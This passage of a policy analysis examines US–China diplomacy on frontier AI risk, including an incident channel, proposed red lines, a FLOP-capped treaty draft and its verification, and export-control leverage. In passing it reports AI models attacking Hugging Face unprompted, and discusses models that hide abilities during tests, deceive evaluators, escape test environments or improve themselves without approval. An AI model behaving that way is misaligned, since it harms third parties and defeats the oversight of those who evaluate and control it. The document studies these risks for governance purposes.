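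Xiao wants more expert dialogue on frontier risks, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cybersecurity. She says experts in unofficial dialogue have kept discussing loss of control, biological risks and the meaning of terms despite political tension. In her experience, experts from both countries have similar concerns, and she doesn't claim that China is more afraid. She singles out two dangers, cyberattacks and biological misuse.

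Her case has an obvious gap, because she asks Washington to stop treating every aspect of AI as part of a contest with China but asks for no change from Beijing. An American official could fairly reply that Chinese delegates brought the contest into the Geneva meeting. Still, her list closely resembles what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, and neither depends on Beijing being more afraid than Washington of losing control of AI.

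### Five deliverables, and the trouble with talking

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to work towards five results:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would justify slowing development.
3. A working group, with a date for its first meeting, to compare how each side uses testing and restrictions to "pace the frontier", which means to moderate the speed of AI development.
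4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on keeping AI under control.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control, with a commitment to discuss pacing.

The governments agreed on something like the first proposal. The proposed definition of a security threat echoes a state television post that asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition". The think tank would start with a narrow definition and expand it later. An agreed definition could make it clearer when to use the incident channel. The risk for Washington is that Beijing could then argue that export controls fall outside the definition and are therefore mere competition.

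The working group depends on much more of the premise than the red phone does. Beijing would have to fear losing control, and people who can direct Chinese laboratories would have to share that fear and be willing to slow down because of it. If the group took years to agree on anything, the fear would also have to last that long. Asking whether China is open to pacing requires none of this, which is a good reason to ask. As War on the Rocks points out, the dialogue and channel agreed in September wouldn't restrain either country's AI development, and they include no verification or enforcement.

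That adds to the suspicion that dialogue becomes a substitute for action. War on the Rocks accepts that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Diplomacy in 2026 gives this worry some support, since several months of it mainly produced agreements to talk again and a channel without published rules. But there is little evidence that the governments would have done more without the talks. Washington was resisting new curbs on AI for its own reasons.

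The history of the nuclear hotline is mildly encouraging. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. It didn't end the arms race or require either side to reveal a weapon. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to abandon, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. A sudden halt can still be useful, because the other side learns from it that something has changed.

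Sheehan's parallel approach deals with the problem better than the working group does, because if each government makes its AI safer regardless of what the other agrees to, neither can use a slow negotiation as an excuse for waiting. But his approach does nothing about the race except help each side learn a little more about what the other is doing.

### Locks, seatbelts and open research

As a fourth deliverable, the United States would share techniques for making AI safe. The Cold War precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The Soviet Union was America's main enemy, but each country was safer if the other's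 weapons stayed under control.

RAND also describes two less successful cases, China and Pakistan, where a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, which made working together easier. American policymakers also worried that better locks might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, raising the overall danger. RAND compares this to giving a reckless driver seatbelts and brakes. Likewise, a Chinese army that trusted its AI more might put it in charge of more things.

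AI techniques raise a problem that nuclear locks don't, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives three ways in which safety work can make AI more capable:

- Some techniques serve both purposes directly. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, which can make a model less harmful, but also more useful or more loyal to the Communist Party.
- Others can be turned round. A test of whether a model can hack could help someone train a model to hack.
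- Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers short of chips.

Knight and Singer's rule deals fairly well with the second problem, since they would withhold the contents of such a test. Sheehan offers a broader standard, under which America should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The principle is sound, but his numbers are only an illustration, and nobody can measure either percentage reliably in advance. For example, the internal research RAND mentions would have looked purely like safety work until someone used it to build a better model.

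RAND therefore thinks it safer to discuss management, such as how companies should report incidents, than to cooperate on technical work. America could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it. Such discussions are a sensible place to begin, but they leave out much of what would help engineers prevent another Hugging Face attack.

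The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest work on alignment and control. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and control means keeping it contained even if it doesn't. The think tank argues that better techniques aren't a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret only makes it more likely that someone else builds a dangerous model. It would consider having the United States publish some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies might use it in their open-weight models, which people download around the world.

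The case for one-sided publication doesn't depend on any of the five claims. Publication would arguably do the most good if Beijing weren't very worried, since Chinese laboratories would then be less likely to do the work themselves. But the think tank is too quick to dismiss the risk of helping competitors. Training on human ratings was alignment research, and it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Some control techniques, such as ways to detect a model trying to escape its test environment, look much safer to publish because they add little to what the model can do.

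Chinese researchers may also find many of the same techniques on their own. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a Jewish World Review column. The number of papers doesn't measure their quality, but the increase weakens the case for secrecy and improves the chance that America would get something in return. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up.

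### Reassuring the Party

The most sensitive proposal, from Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), is for Washington to reassure Beijing that it doesn't mean to use AI to destabilise Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened their power at home, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or merge their AI industry into one national champion. Feeling secure would give them more room to take precautions.

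This argument centres on fear of America, which Beijing does seem to feel. In April 2025 Brundage and Werner thought that Chinese leaders didn't yet see AI as a threat to the Party's survival. Seventeen months later, China's state security minister put political subversion first in his list of AI dangers and used American models to illustrate the cyber threat. Reassurance therefore looks more useful than when Brundage and Werner proposed it, but also harder to achieve.

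One suggestion is that the American government pay to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which would protect everyone who uses it, including people in China. This is worth doing anyway, but Chinese leaders would learn little about American intentions from it, because a government that hoped to undermine the Party would still want to fix software that American banks rely on. A promise not to use AI to stir up dissent would address their fear more directly, but the United States can't easily prove that it isn't running a secret operation. Washington also couldn't promise that American chatbots will avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square, and the Party would find talk of it threatening even if no American official were involved.

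American politics is another obstacle. Brundage and Werner hoped that Trump's fondness for deals and lack of interest in spreading liberal values would make reassurance easier. Trump has called Xi a friend, but he has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and his Treasury secretary has said that nothing would matter if China won. Chinese leaders who hear both messages have little reason to rely on the friendlier one.

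Reassurance also depends on the premise more than it first appears to. It requires Chinese leaders who already fear losing control of AI and would be more careful if they felt less threatened, though they need not be more worried than Washington. If they are like the officials in Mint's account, who recognise the danger but don't intend to slow down while they are behind, a reassured China would use the reduced pressure to catch up.

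## Which joint red lines have been proposed, and could they hold?

A red line is more demanding for Beijing than a briefing because it commits China not to do something. How demanding it is depends on what it forbids. The two governments could agree not to use AI for certain purposes, not to allow systems that behave in certain ways, or not to build more advanced systems at all. A ban on building more advanced systems would do the most to prevent loss of control, but it would also require the greatest sacrifices and the most intrusive inspections.

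### Lines on what governments do with AI

The Biden–Xi sentence on nuclear weapons is still the closest thing to a red line that both governments have put in writing, and some experts want to extend it. Two published proposals in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

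Like Xiao, they worry that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack. A government that found an AI system in its nuclear command network might have only minutes to decide which it was facing.

Jiang also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. If an officer had ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, for example, one army might say that a human was in control while the other might not. Kitsch Liao told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Bessent's shifting descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding suggest that this work has barely begun.

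These lines wouldn't slow any laboratory, and some would need little inspection. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither Biden nor Xi made his restraint on nuclear decisions depend on the other's. They negotiated when and how to announce it, but each would have kept to it anyway, so the pledge is easy to keep. Sisson's line on infrastructure would require each side to give up more, since a fully automatic cyberweapon would be faster than one that needs an order.

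### Lines on what AI systems may do

The best-known list of forbidden behaviours comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants met in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
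- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Four of the five red lines address loss of control directly, so this list is far more relevant to the premise than the nuclear pledge. But the signatories were scientists and policy experts, and neither government has adopted the list. It also leaves a lot open, including how much damage counts as serious. That threshold determines whether OpenAI's models crossed the fourth line when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to.

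The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It offered examples but left the choice to governments. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had not agreed on any enforceable red lines. Unless Trump and Xi unexpectedly do so at the G20 summit in Miami, the two leading AI powers will miss the campaign's deadline.

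Paul Triolo's list is closer to what officials already discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the two governments could define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties such as terrorists. Most of these concern misuse, so Beijing could accept them without believing that a machine might ever escape human control. Model theft would be the awkward one. Washington already accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), so a promise to stop would seem to Beijing like an admission of guilt.

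### Lines on building AI

A 2025 South China Morning Post article proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which limits would apply only once models came too close to causing a global threat. A network of national AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China, would judge whether a model was safe. Governments would make developers cooperate by controlling their access to computing power. These controls would apply equally to America and China and replace America's export controls.

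The condition makes the treaty easy to sign, because someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away expects to give up nothing for decades. But it also postpones the argument about danger until much more is at stake. The laboratory closest to the trigger would have a strong incentive to deny reaching it, and its government might support the denial.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that the two countries might eventually put a "speed limit" on AI progress, though he told CBS that this would probably be very difficult. Some American politicians want to go further. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027.

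In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe in detail what a ban would involve. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using today's models.

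The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. Its main tool would be a cap on the arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather cap what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

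| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10^22 FLOP** | No permission needed |
| **10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| **Above 10^24 FLOP** | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and could use only methods from an approved list. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models are open-weight, so governments can't stop people from using them but could still prevent large upgrades.

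The cap works only if the parties know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared sites and register it. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

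The exemption for small clusters fits the caps fairly well. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A company could therefore train a small model in private, but it would struggle to train a big one unless it secretly linked many small clusters, which the draft also forbids.

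More efficient training methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. So they would also ban research into more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

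The restriction on research is the most troubling part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. But they are right that a cap on computing power alone would weaken over time. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and might then try other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

Scher and colleagues also accept that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo that their institute, MIRI, updated in October 2026, collects statements such as Xi's July warning about loss of control and presents them as a "willingness to engage" on global governance. But a government willing to engage could still refuse to let American inspectors decide which models Chinese companies may train.

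### What it would take to keep one line

If Trump and Xi agreed to a short version of the Beijing scientists' first red line, they would ban AI from improving itself without human approval. That sounds much more modest than a ban on superintelligence.

Negotiators would first have to define "improves itself". A ban covering only models that change their own parameters would leave a company free to have a model train its successor instead. A ban on any contribution by AI to AI research would outlaw ordinary work, since some large technology companies say models already write a substantial part of their code. The rule would have to fall between these, perhaps by covering only systems that choose experiments, run them and start new training runs by themselves.

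"Approval" is just as hard to define. A model might propose 500 changes a day to an engineer who accepts them all without reading them. A stricter rule could require a named person to approve each training run above a certain size, after seeing what the AI had changed and why. That would slow the work, so companies would push for a looser rule.

The two governments would then need a way to test whether a model was near the red line. They could give it a researcher's tools and see how much it improves a smaller model in a week without help. For the results to be comparable, testers in both countries would have to use the same tasks, computing budget and pass mark. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes tests for extreme risks in both countries as nascent and largely unstandardised. It adds that models change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities, so one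 test wouldn't be enough. A model might also hide its abilities during testing.

Chinese experts know about these problems. By September 2026 the standards committee TC260 had released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists among its risks models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework is only guidance. It gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to keep watching a model in training.

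China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, and regulators can then examine the training data and algorithms behind it. A laboratory that used a self-improving model only for its own research might therefore escape much of this scrutiny, even though this is the kind of model the red line is meant to cover. America has a similar gap. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with continuing access to training, but American regulation does not require this. If Trump and Xi agreed to the red line, neither government could yet reliably check that its own laboratories were complying.

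Checking across the border would be harder still. If a Chinese laboratory's models suddenly improved, its AI might have been redesigning itself, or its engineers might have found better data or copied an American model. A data centre would look much the same from outside in each case. To find out which had happened, American inspectors would need training records, which contain trade secrets and which the laboratory could falsify. They would probably also need the right to visit at short notice and question the staff. So this modest line would require much of the inspection system in Scher and colleagues' draft, but without the simple number that makes a training cap easier to check.

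### Can anyone verify an agreement?

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, thinks inspections would not work. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. He contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear agreements.

He is close to right about behaviour such as self-improvement, but less so about very large training runs, which need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. They also point to arms control, where rivals have accepted a great deal of inspection. The United States and the former Soviet states carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I treaty on nuclear weapons. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities.

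The comparison with missiles has limits, because a company can use the same chip to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors would need continuing physical access to be sure how today's chips are being used. That would put Chinese officials inside American data centres, and Congress would probably object even more strongly than the White House. Engineers might eventually build tamper-resistant chips that report how they are being used, but Scher and colleagues say remote verification methods are still at an early stage.

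Sacks also said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. Better inspections wouldn't answer this separate objection, because if Beijing doesn't want a limit, there will be nothing to inspect.

### Is it too early, or nearly too late?

MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines or restrictions on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. Recent history supports their caution, since even the sentence on nuclear weapons took a long time to negotiate. Sullivan writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

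Scher and colleagues reply that waiting makes a treaty harder to enforce. More chips spread around the world each year, governments may build secret facilities, and better methods let developers do more with each chip. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If methods improve threefold in a year, a developer could then match it with a run that only just reaches the level their cap bans.

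The two sides disagree less about what to do next than this suggests. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building and add limits in stages. In practice, the two sides differ on whether engineers should start developing inspection tools before politicians want a treaty. Engineers probably should, since the research commits neither government to anything and would take years. Without those tools, leaders suddenly frightened into an agreement would have no good way to check compliance.

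### Keeping a promise in a one-party state

Even a treaty that Beijing sincerely wanted would have to work inside China. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The plan relies on national regulators who are independent of politics and can shut down projects or dissolve companies.

That is a poor fit for China, where regulators answer to the Party. An official who caught a favoured laboratory breaking the rules would have to report it to leaders who may want that laboratory to succeed. Local governments are another weak point because they compete for AI companies and the growth those companies bring. Officials in Hebei and Shandong once protected polluting factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors, until Beijing sent in its own inspectors.

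The pollution case is also fairly encouraging, since enforcement improved once the central leadership insisted on it. In China's civil nuclear industry, Party-led bodies work alongside international inspectors. A treaty could therefore require technical competence and access to sites instead of independent regulators. Scher and colleagues' draft already does much of this, because American and Chinese inspectors would check laboratories in each other's countries regardless of what local regulators reported.

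This solution depends entirely on what the top leaders want, and they may change their minds. A China that made enough good chips of its own would have less to lose by walking out. In the November CNBC interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may still sell them, because they were trying to build their own supply, according to Reuters. He thinks they are probably many years behind, but a treaty meant to last decades can't rely on that lag.

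### Liu Chong's graded response

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to the Ministry of State Security, doubts that fixed lines suit such a fast-moving technology. Days after the September summit, he set out an alternative, which the South Korean news agency Newspim summarised in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어' 만들자 美에 제안* (2026) ("China proposes to the US a 'common language' of AI risk").

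Liu proposes that the two countries adjust their response as the risk changes, rather than draw abstract red lines. They would first agree on how to describe the risk. Liu wants common criteria for when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share its core technology or copy the other's industrial policy, and the arrangement should survive even if their rivalry got worse.

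Liu doesn't supply the levels, at least in Newspim's account, but an invented scale for self-improvement shows how they might work:

| What the AI does | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| Writes code that engineers review | Compare testing methods |
| Plans and runs experiments by itself | Tell each other that a laboratory has reached this stage |
| Designs its successor, with people approving each training run | Require outside checks |
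| Starts training runs without approval | Stop the work until people regain control |

A scale like this could let governments begin with the easy steps and act before a disaster was close, which a single line would not. It also treats an engineer's coding assistant and a runaway research system as different problems.

But the last row is effectively a red line, and it has the same problems as an explicit one. Someone has to decide which level a system has reached, and a lab can always argue that its system is one level lower. Flexible levels may even be easier to evade than a fixed rule, because each side can call its own breach a difference of interpretation.

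Liu's reference to stopping training is still striking because it comes from an institute linked to the ministry whose head left loss of control off his list of AI risks that same month. But one researcher's proposal doesn't show that the ministry would stop any training. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. That request would require very little of Chinese companies.

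### What each line would cost China

The premise's fourth claim is that fear makes Beijing willing to accept limits on China's own AI. Red lines depend on this claim to different degrees, according to what each would require China to give up.

| Line | What China would give up | Why Beijing might accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans decide on nuclear use** | Almost nothing | It seems to want this anyway |
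| **No AI-started attacks on nuclear command or vital infrastructure** | Some speed in a cyberwar | To avoid an accidental war |
| **No AI help with biological weapons** | Some freedom to release open-weight models | To keep such weapons from terrorists |
| **No self-improvement without human approval** | Secrecy, and perhaps a quick way to catch up | Fear of losing control |
| **Conditional treaty** | Little at first, then its most advanced projects | Fear of losing control, or a wish to end export controls |
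| **Scher and colleagues' draft** | New frontier models, secret data centres and much research | Fear of losing control that outweighs the wish to catch up |

Beijing could keep to the first three lines out of self-interest, even if it had no fear of losing control of AI. From the fourth line on, China would have to let the United States look inside its laboratories or give up a chance to overtake it, so fear would have to be a larger part of its motive.

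Some lines would also benefit China, which makes its motives harder to judge. The conditional treaty would free it from America's one-sided chip controls. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would gain a veto over the future of AI, and the United States would give up its lead. A Chinese leader with no fear of runaway AI might find either attractive. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP would constrain Chinese laboratories from the first day, since DeepSeek has already exceeded it. A limit above today's best models would restrain the Americans first, so agreeing to it would reveal much less about what Beijing is prepared to sacrifice.

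Chinese writers tend to prefer arrangements in which the leading country goes first. A February 2026 China Daily article said that countries with advanced AI "bear a greater responsibility" to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. China is one of those countries, but a Chinese negotiator could easily use the sentence to ask for American restraint alone.

Beijing could show, without waiting for Washington, that it would accept a red line that restricts its own companies. It could turn TC260's guidance on self-improvement and deception into law, and give inspectors access to models that companies use only internally.

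## Can Chinese worry be used as leverage?

Beijing hasn't taken steps like these on its own, so some Americans want to use its fears as leverage, though their plans differ widely. Elon Musk says he warned Chinese officials that AI could depose them. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, wants a narrow deal while America controls the chips that China needs. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing isn't frightened enough to bargain, so he would try to frighten it more. Other writers want to change Washington's position, and quote worried Chinese officials to Americans who say that China will never slow down.

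### Telling the Party that it could lose power

Musk spent three days in China at the end of May 2023. That July he told two members of Congress, in a live audio discussion on Twitter, that he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a "digital superintelligence" could take power from the Communist Party. He thought the warning had "resonated" because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence", according to the South China Morning Post.

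Press reports confirm that Musk met senior officials on the trip, but not what he told them about AI. He met the foreign minister, the ministers for commerce and technology, and Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary who met Hinton two years later. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) cites a Reuters report that he also met Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and the Party's sixth-ranking official, though neither Musk nor the government announced the meeting. The foreign ministry's press release on his first meeting quotes him on supply chains. Musk is therefore the only source for the claim that he raised the Party's survival and that the argument worked. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, and Musk admitted during the discussion to "some vested interests in China", as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

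Musk also said, correctly, that Beijing was taking action on regulation, but the regulator had published draft rules for generative AI in April, before he arrived. Six days after his Twitter discussion, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a line that MIRI later included in its collection of Chinese statements. Chinese officials were evidently thinking about human control that summer, whether or not Musk influenced them.

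Even if Chinese leaders believed Musk's warning, it is unclear what Washington would gain. The Party would want tighter control of AI, which it could get at home without conceding anything to America. If Beijing mainly fears a reckless American laboratory, as the Center for American Progress suggests, it would ask for limits on OpenAI and Anthropic. The warning can also sound like a threat when an American delivers it. Chen Yixin put political subversion first in his list of AI dangers, and talk of American technology toppling the Party would undo the reassurance that some advocates of outreach recommend. Musk's appeal is persuasion rather than leverage, and Chinese leaders would have less reason to distrust the same argument from Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao.

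### Beall's "competition floor"

Beall set out his bargain in Townhall on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* proposes a "competition floor". Above the floor, America would compete as hard as it could on models, chips and market share, and would tighten export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on weaponised AI and runaway AI, because either could hurt both countries. Beall asked the summit only for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk, and an official on each side with the authority to work out the rest.

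Beall thinks the chip controls make it possible to use Chinese worry as leverage. He reports that every Chinese counterpart he met complained about export controls, restrictions on renting computing power and trade blacklists, in that order, before asking to talk about managing risk instead of competition. He says the 2024 Geneva meeting produced nothing "because there was no leverage," and that there is leverage now.

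That doesn't fit well with what happened in Geneva in 2024. The American chip controls were already 19 months old, and the Chinese delegates complained about them at length. If chips gave Washington leverage over AI safety in 2026, they should have given it some in 2024. The larger change between those years was the arrival of models like Mythos, which made the danger concrete for both governments.

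The bargain also offers Beijing no relief from export controls in return for cooperating on runaway AI, because Beall wants the controls to tighten whatever Beijing does. His proposal depends instead on the danger both sides face, and he more or less says so when he writes that mutual threat is a foundation that works without trust. This makes the proposal more plausible, since Beijing would only have to act in its own interest, but it also means that the chip controls do little to secure Beijing's cooperation.

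Events since May fit this reading. At talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. They agreed on an incident channel within a week, so Washington got much of the coordination that Beall wanted without offering any chips. Outsiders cannot tell whether pressure from existing controls helped.

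### McGuire's case for pressure first

McGuire rejects the premise that Beijing is already worried enough to cooperate. His argument is the most developed of the four. In a piece written before the May summit, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. China's leaders care most about falling further behind the United States in AI, and much less about what terrorists might do with dangerous models. They are about eight months behind and think they can catch up.
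2. They therefore treat safety talks as a way to get American technology, as they did in Geneva.
3. They would see any limit on Chinese AI as a form of arms control, which China has long refused to accept from the United States in any substantive form. It also has a poor record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make.
4. So long as China thinks it can catch up and doesn't fear punishment for cheating, no effective agreement is possible. It would be extremely unlikely to sign, nobody could verify its compliance, and it would probably cheat.
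5. Washington can change this by closing the loopholes in its export controls. China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so its companies depend on American technology. Strict controls could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months.
6. A China that far behind would fear American AI. It would then accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's, and would keep to them because superior American models could catch it cheating.

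He considers two alternatives and thinks both are gambles. Washington could loosen the controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up, or it could wait for an AI disaster to push the two countries to cooperate, as the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed Washington and Moscow.

His first point is probably right, since both governments seem to fear the other's lead more than they fear losing control. The second is more doubtful. McGuire writes that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on the same National Security Council, remembers nearly the opposite. He says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first gave the idea a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls, and agreed to talk when it saw little downside. If Gewirtz is right, Beijing didn't seek the talks as a route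 to chips, even if its delegates used them that way once they got to Geneva.

Much of McGuire's argument on arms control depends on Chinese cheating, but he doesn't go through examples of it. He is more specific about attitudes, saying that strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. He accepts that China's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was a sensible step but expects it to remain the only one of its kind, because he thinks neither Beijing nor Washington would willingly give up AI's benefits in any other military field. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be a counterexample if the two governments wrote it down.

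#### How far could controls stretch the lead?

McGuire doesn't show how he gets to 18 or 24 months, but figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, allow a rough check. The institute forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Perfect enforcement against both would remove about 40 per cent of China's supply.

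Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. If China lost 40 per cent of its computing power, its laboratories could make up the loss in five or six months, and the American lead would grow from eight months to about 14. The lead would reach 18 months if China lost about 60 per cent, and 24 months if it lost about 77 per cent.

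These sums leave out the new chips that both countries add every year. If controls permanently slowed that growth in China, the gap would keep widening. Still, the sums suggest that to reach McGuire's figures, Washington would have to cut off the chips China buys legally and the tools it uses to make its own, as well as the chips it rents and smuggles. McGuire wants to do all of this, but it would take years, and the Trump administration still licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip.

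#### Would a China that far behind give in?

The outcome then depends on how China's leaders would react to a wide gap. McGuire returned to this question on 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He now put the American lead at six months to a year, and argued that rivals have signed strategic arms treaties only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it couldn't win. In his view, a deal therefore requires China to conclude that it will not catch up.

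His main precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States only 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country couldn't afford to continue the arms race.

The trouble is that the Soviet Union then declined, and McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists put part of the blame on its concessions. When Beall mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Chinese leaders know this history well and strongly want to avoid resembling Gorbachev. A Chinese leader who found himself two years behind might put everything into catching up, steal more, or threaten Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

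Also, McGuire wants Beijing to fear American power, while the premise is about fear of losing control of AI. American restraint could relieve the fear of American power, but so could a Chinese model of equal strength. In models of the AI race, a government that expects to lose everything if its rival wins has more reason to race, unless it thinks racing is hopeless. Some Chinese researchers may already think so, if Daniel Remler is right about their despair over Mythos, but there is no sign that Xi does.

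American experts disagree on whether weakness makes Beijing more cooperative. Kyle Chan thinks it does. Seth Center led the State Department's delegation in Geneva. According to WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), the changes since then that he said might give China a different posture include the confidence it has gained from having several capable models of its own. If that confidence makes it easier for Beijing to discuss risk, maximum pressure would be counterproductive.

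*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), sets out a related plan that is closer to leverage in the strict sense. It argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and proposes using "the threat of throttling" to get a deal in which both countries slow down. Beijing would gain by agreeing because Washington would then not carry out the threat. McGuire would tighten the controls first and keep them outside the talks, so Beijing could gain only some modest restraint by American laboratories from an agreement, and Washington might well be reluctant to offer that once it was two years ahead.

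### The chip rule of November 2026

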